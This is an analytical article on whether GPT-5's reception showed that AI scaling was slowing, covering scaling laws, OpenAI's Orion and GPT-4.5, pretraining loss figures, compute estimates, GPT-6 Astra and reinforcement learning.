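The report could have influenced coverage of the launch. Techmeme, The Decoder and Mashable had spread its claim about a smaller leap several days before anyone outside OpenAI's circle of testers could try the model, and journalists often start from what other journalists have written. After the launch, The Information continued the theme with a newsletter headlined "GPT-5 Ushers In AI's 'Trough of Disillusionment'", which uses the consultancy Gartner's name for the slump that follows a wave of hype.

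There is little evidence that the report affected how GPT-5 was received. The loss of GPT-4o and the new persona set off the backlash, and The Decoder's summary of the report had predicted neither. Reviewers could try GPT-5 within hours of its release. Some of the story was also public long before August. In February, Understanding AI argued that GPT-4.5 was the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5. If anything, a warning that the leap would be modest should have softened readers' disappointment.

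A good test of whether the report shaped opinions of GPT-5 would compare the verdicts of people who had read the forecast with those of people who hadn't, but no such comparison seems to exist. The report may have given industry readers and other journalists a ready explanation for what they saw, but most ChatGPT users had probably never heard of it and would have missed GPT-4o just as much without it.

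## Did GPT-5's troubles show that scaling was slowing?

OpenAI's troubles showed that one company had gained less than it hoped from a much larger model. They were weak evidence that AI progress as a whole was slowing, and no evidence that scaling laws had stopped working. People in the debate used "scaling" for all three, so they could mistake a disappointing product for a finding about the technology.

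### What "scaling" can mean

Scaling laws are measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as model size, data and training compute grow. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−α)

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text (its loss), *C* is the training compute, *L*∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable error, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of the rest. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, which would fail only if well-run larger models had losses clearly above the curve.

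Even if the scaling law holds exactly, a company can decide against more pretraining because the next 11% is too expensive or because customers won't notice it. AI progress can also continue without larger pretraining runs, because developers can improve post-training or use more computation for each answer.

The August report is mainly relevant to the question of cost. Testing the scaling laws would require data on how prediction error changes with compute, which neither the report's free opening nor any other outlet's summary gives.

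### Orion

The same three reporters had begun covering this story for The Information in November 2024, with "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". In the opening, which is free to read, they wrote that the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar products seemed to be improving more slowly, and that Google faced similar challenges.

The details are behind the paywall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said that Orion was better than GPT-4 at language but not consistently better at programming, and that it might cost more to run. Developers had already used most of the good public text. OpenAI set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder in response, and trained Orion partly on text that GPT-4 and o1 had written. One employee warned that Orion might resemble those older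 models in some ways.

In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was over budget and months late, and that there might not be enough data in the world for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 two months later. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

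The Decoder relays two causes from the August 2025 report, and neither contradicts the scaling laws. One is the shortage of good web text. The usual scaling curves assume that data grows along with the model, so a developer who runs out of good text should expect to fall short of them. The other is that ideas that helped small models stopped helping at full size. Researchers test ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, and when an idea doesn't carry over, the large model turns out worse than planned. Both problems cost money, but better data or better methods could fix them.

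In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that show how far Orion fell short. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms:

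*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99 and GPT-4's as about 0.91. The other figures below come from a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability, which also reflects post-training.

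| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The Information's sources were therefore right, at least on this measure, that Orion brought a smaller gain. But GPT-4.5 still predicted text better than any earlier OpenAI model, as expected from the scaling laws. It also scored ten points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, but o3 had gained 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss.

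### The sceptics

Gary Marcus had long argued that language models built on the Transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, were approaching their limits. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, so his view doesn't depend on The Information's 2025 report, but GPT-5 gave him a new example.

In *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an August 2025 New Yorker essay, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued more specifically that the gains from larger pretraining runs had faded and that the industry had turned to post-training instead. He compared this to souping up a car rather than building a more powerful one. His argument doesn't depend on the August report either, since he was writing after GPT-5's launch and could point to the model itself.

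Newport described the change in strategy accurately, but his pessimism about it looks less justified given Anthropic's index, on which a model improved through post-training scored higher than one with more pre-training. Still, in August 2025 nobody could rule out that post-training would soon run out of easy gains.

### GPT-5 was not a larger model

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is the best reply to the sceptics. GPT-5 broke with the hundredfold growth in training compute between earlier generations, and probably used less than GPT-4.5. Staying on the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) for pretraining alone, according to Transformer. So GPT-5 couldn't show that a further scale-up had failed, because OpenAI hadn't attempted one.

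Epoch AI illustrates OpenAI's choice with round figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, it would have cost $202 million in total. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could match its overall performance for $22 million, with $20 million spent on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

Scaling up post-training was also cheaper than scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the example, tripling post-training compute adds $4 million, while tripling pretraining compute adds $40 million for the smaller model and $400 million for a model the size of GPT-4.5.

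Post-training could not remain the cheap part of training for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. These figures are only illustrative. The tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 actually cost closer to $500 million.

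OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, this would have taken too long. A larger model runs more slowly through its practice tasks, each experiment costs more, and OpenAI lacked enough good post-training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January report from the AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 points out in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. The loss figures support the claim for o1 and o3, whose values nearly match GPT-4o's, but the published table doesn't include GPT-5.

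Altman said that scaling laws "absolutely" still held, and the evidence since then supports him. But his answer didn't settle whether larger pretraining runs were worth the money. OpenAI chose to spend its money elsewhere in 2025, as one would expect if pretraining had become a worse investment than the alternative. To that extent, the report's pessimism about pretraining was justified.

The conclusion that scaling was slowing was less justified for the industry as a whole. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from scaling up pretraining while OpenAI was relying on its old base model. By early December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had done so well that Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to The Information. If scaling up pretraining had stopped improving models at every company, Google should not have been able to gain on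 OpenAI in this way.

### OpenAI returns to pretraining

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a podcast in December 2025 that the company had spent the last half year "supercharging our pre-training efforts". The transcript, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), shows that he spoke a few days after Gemini 3 came out, so the work began around June. At that time, according to The Information's source, no model in development seemed good enough to be called GPT-5.

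Chen's remark about rebuilding the pretraining team fits both sides of the debate. It is consistent with the report's claim that pretraining had gone badly, but a company would be unlikely to rebuild the team if it thought pretraining could not improve its models further.

The first result to reach the press was a model codenamed Garlic. The Information reported that Chen told colleagues it did well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in coding and reasoning. Its reporter expected the model to be released as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, reportedly on a new base model, but its codename was Spud, so it is unclear what became of Garlic. According to CalcSnippets' *OpenAI’s 10GW Compute Push*, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's newer GB200 systems at its site in Abilene, Texas.

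*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and Pachocki connects a model with a loss of about 0.76 to its groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop in loss from GPT-4 to that model is nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

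These figures rule out a lasting pretraining plateau at OpenAI. They also partly support the report, because they show a slow stretch before 2026 that included the whole period it covered. However, they don't cleanly test the scaling laws. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, since a chart over time can't separate the effects of larger runs from those of better methods. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so adding more code to the training data could explain some of the improvement.

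Better methods clearly mattered at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what the old trend would have required for GPT-5.

### Was GPT-6 the larger model that Epoch AI predicted?

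Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later. OpenAI said it trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The hardware makes this easy to believe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (An older, rougher list by Epoch AI gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵.) According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, GPT-6 Astra used chips from the newer Grace Blackwell generation. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would pass the low end of the GPT-4.5 range in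 about two weeks and the high end in 66 days.

So the forecast almost certainly came true, although OpenAI has not published a total. By the same estimate, GPT-4.5 itself fell well short of the 10²⁷ FLOP that another full generation would have needed, so Orion was disappointing but tested only a partial step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to investment in pretraining, RL and alignment together, and reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In April 2025, the released version of o3 solved about 10% of an easier mix of FrontierMath problems.

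### Progress since August 2025

On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles that o3-preview had done so well on, GPT-5 scored 9.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 95.8%. Practice on similar puzzles may have helped, as it probably did with o3-preview. But it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AI systems also proved famous open problems in mathematics in the 15 months between the two releases.

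In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. That described the evidence at the time well, and better than "slowing" did. The change in OpenAI's loss curve six months later looks like the kind of jump he had not yet seen.

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, was forecasting in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. Few people would have shortened their forecasts so sharply after a year of stagnation, but this forecast may turn out wrong, and a forecast can't refute the claim that progress was slowing in 2025.

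### The hope for reinforcement learning

The Information had reported on researchers' hopes for RL, and those researchers were right about mathematics and programming. Kourabi and Patel credit post-training and RL with all of the improvement in OpenAI's models over 18 months.

RL contributed in other companies' models too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models such as OpenAI's.

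But RL also has a shortage of data. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas developers must build most RL tasks from scratch, each with a way to score the answer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, for its agents to practise on.

Scoring is hardest for work without a right answer. OpenAI's proposed solution was the "universal verifier", in which one model grades another's answers and can look things up as it does so. The main account of it seems to be in a separate paywalled article, since Rocket Drew, who co-wrote that article, was not one of the August report's three authors. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

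Success in mathematics is weak evidence of success in creative writing. Editors may disagree completely about a short story, so a grading model trained on their opinions has no settled answer to learn. Mathematicians usually agree on whether a written proof is valid, even though a program may struggle to check it.

Chen, OpenAI's head of research, described the same obstacle in June 2026, in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). He said that RL was least directly useful in fields "where things are hard to grade", such as creative writing, and that it was taking off where there was "cold hard truth". He added that many people were working on techniques for the subjective fields, but he did not describe the problem as solved, ten months after the reports about OpenAI's universal verifier.
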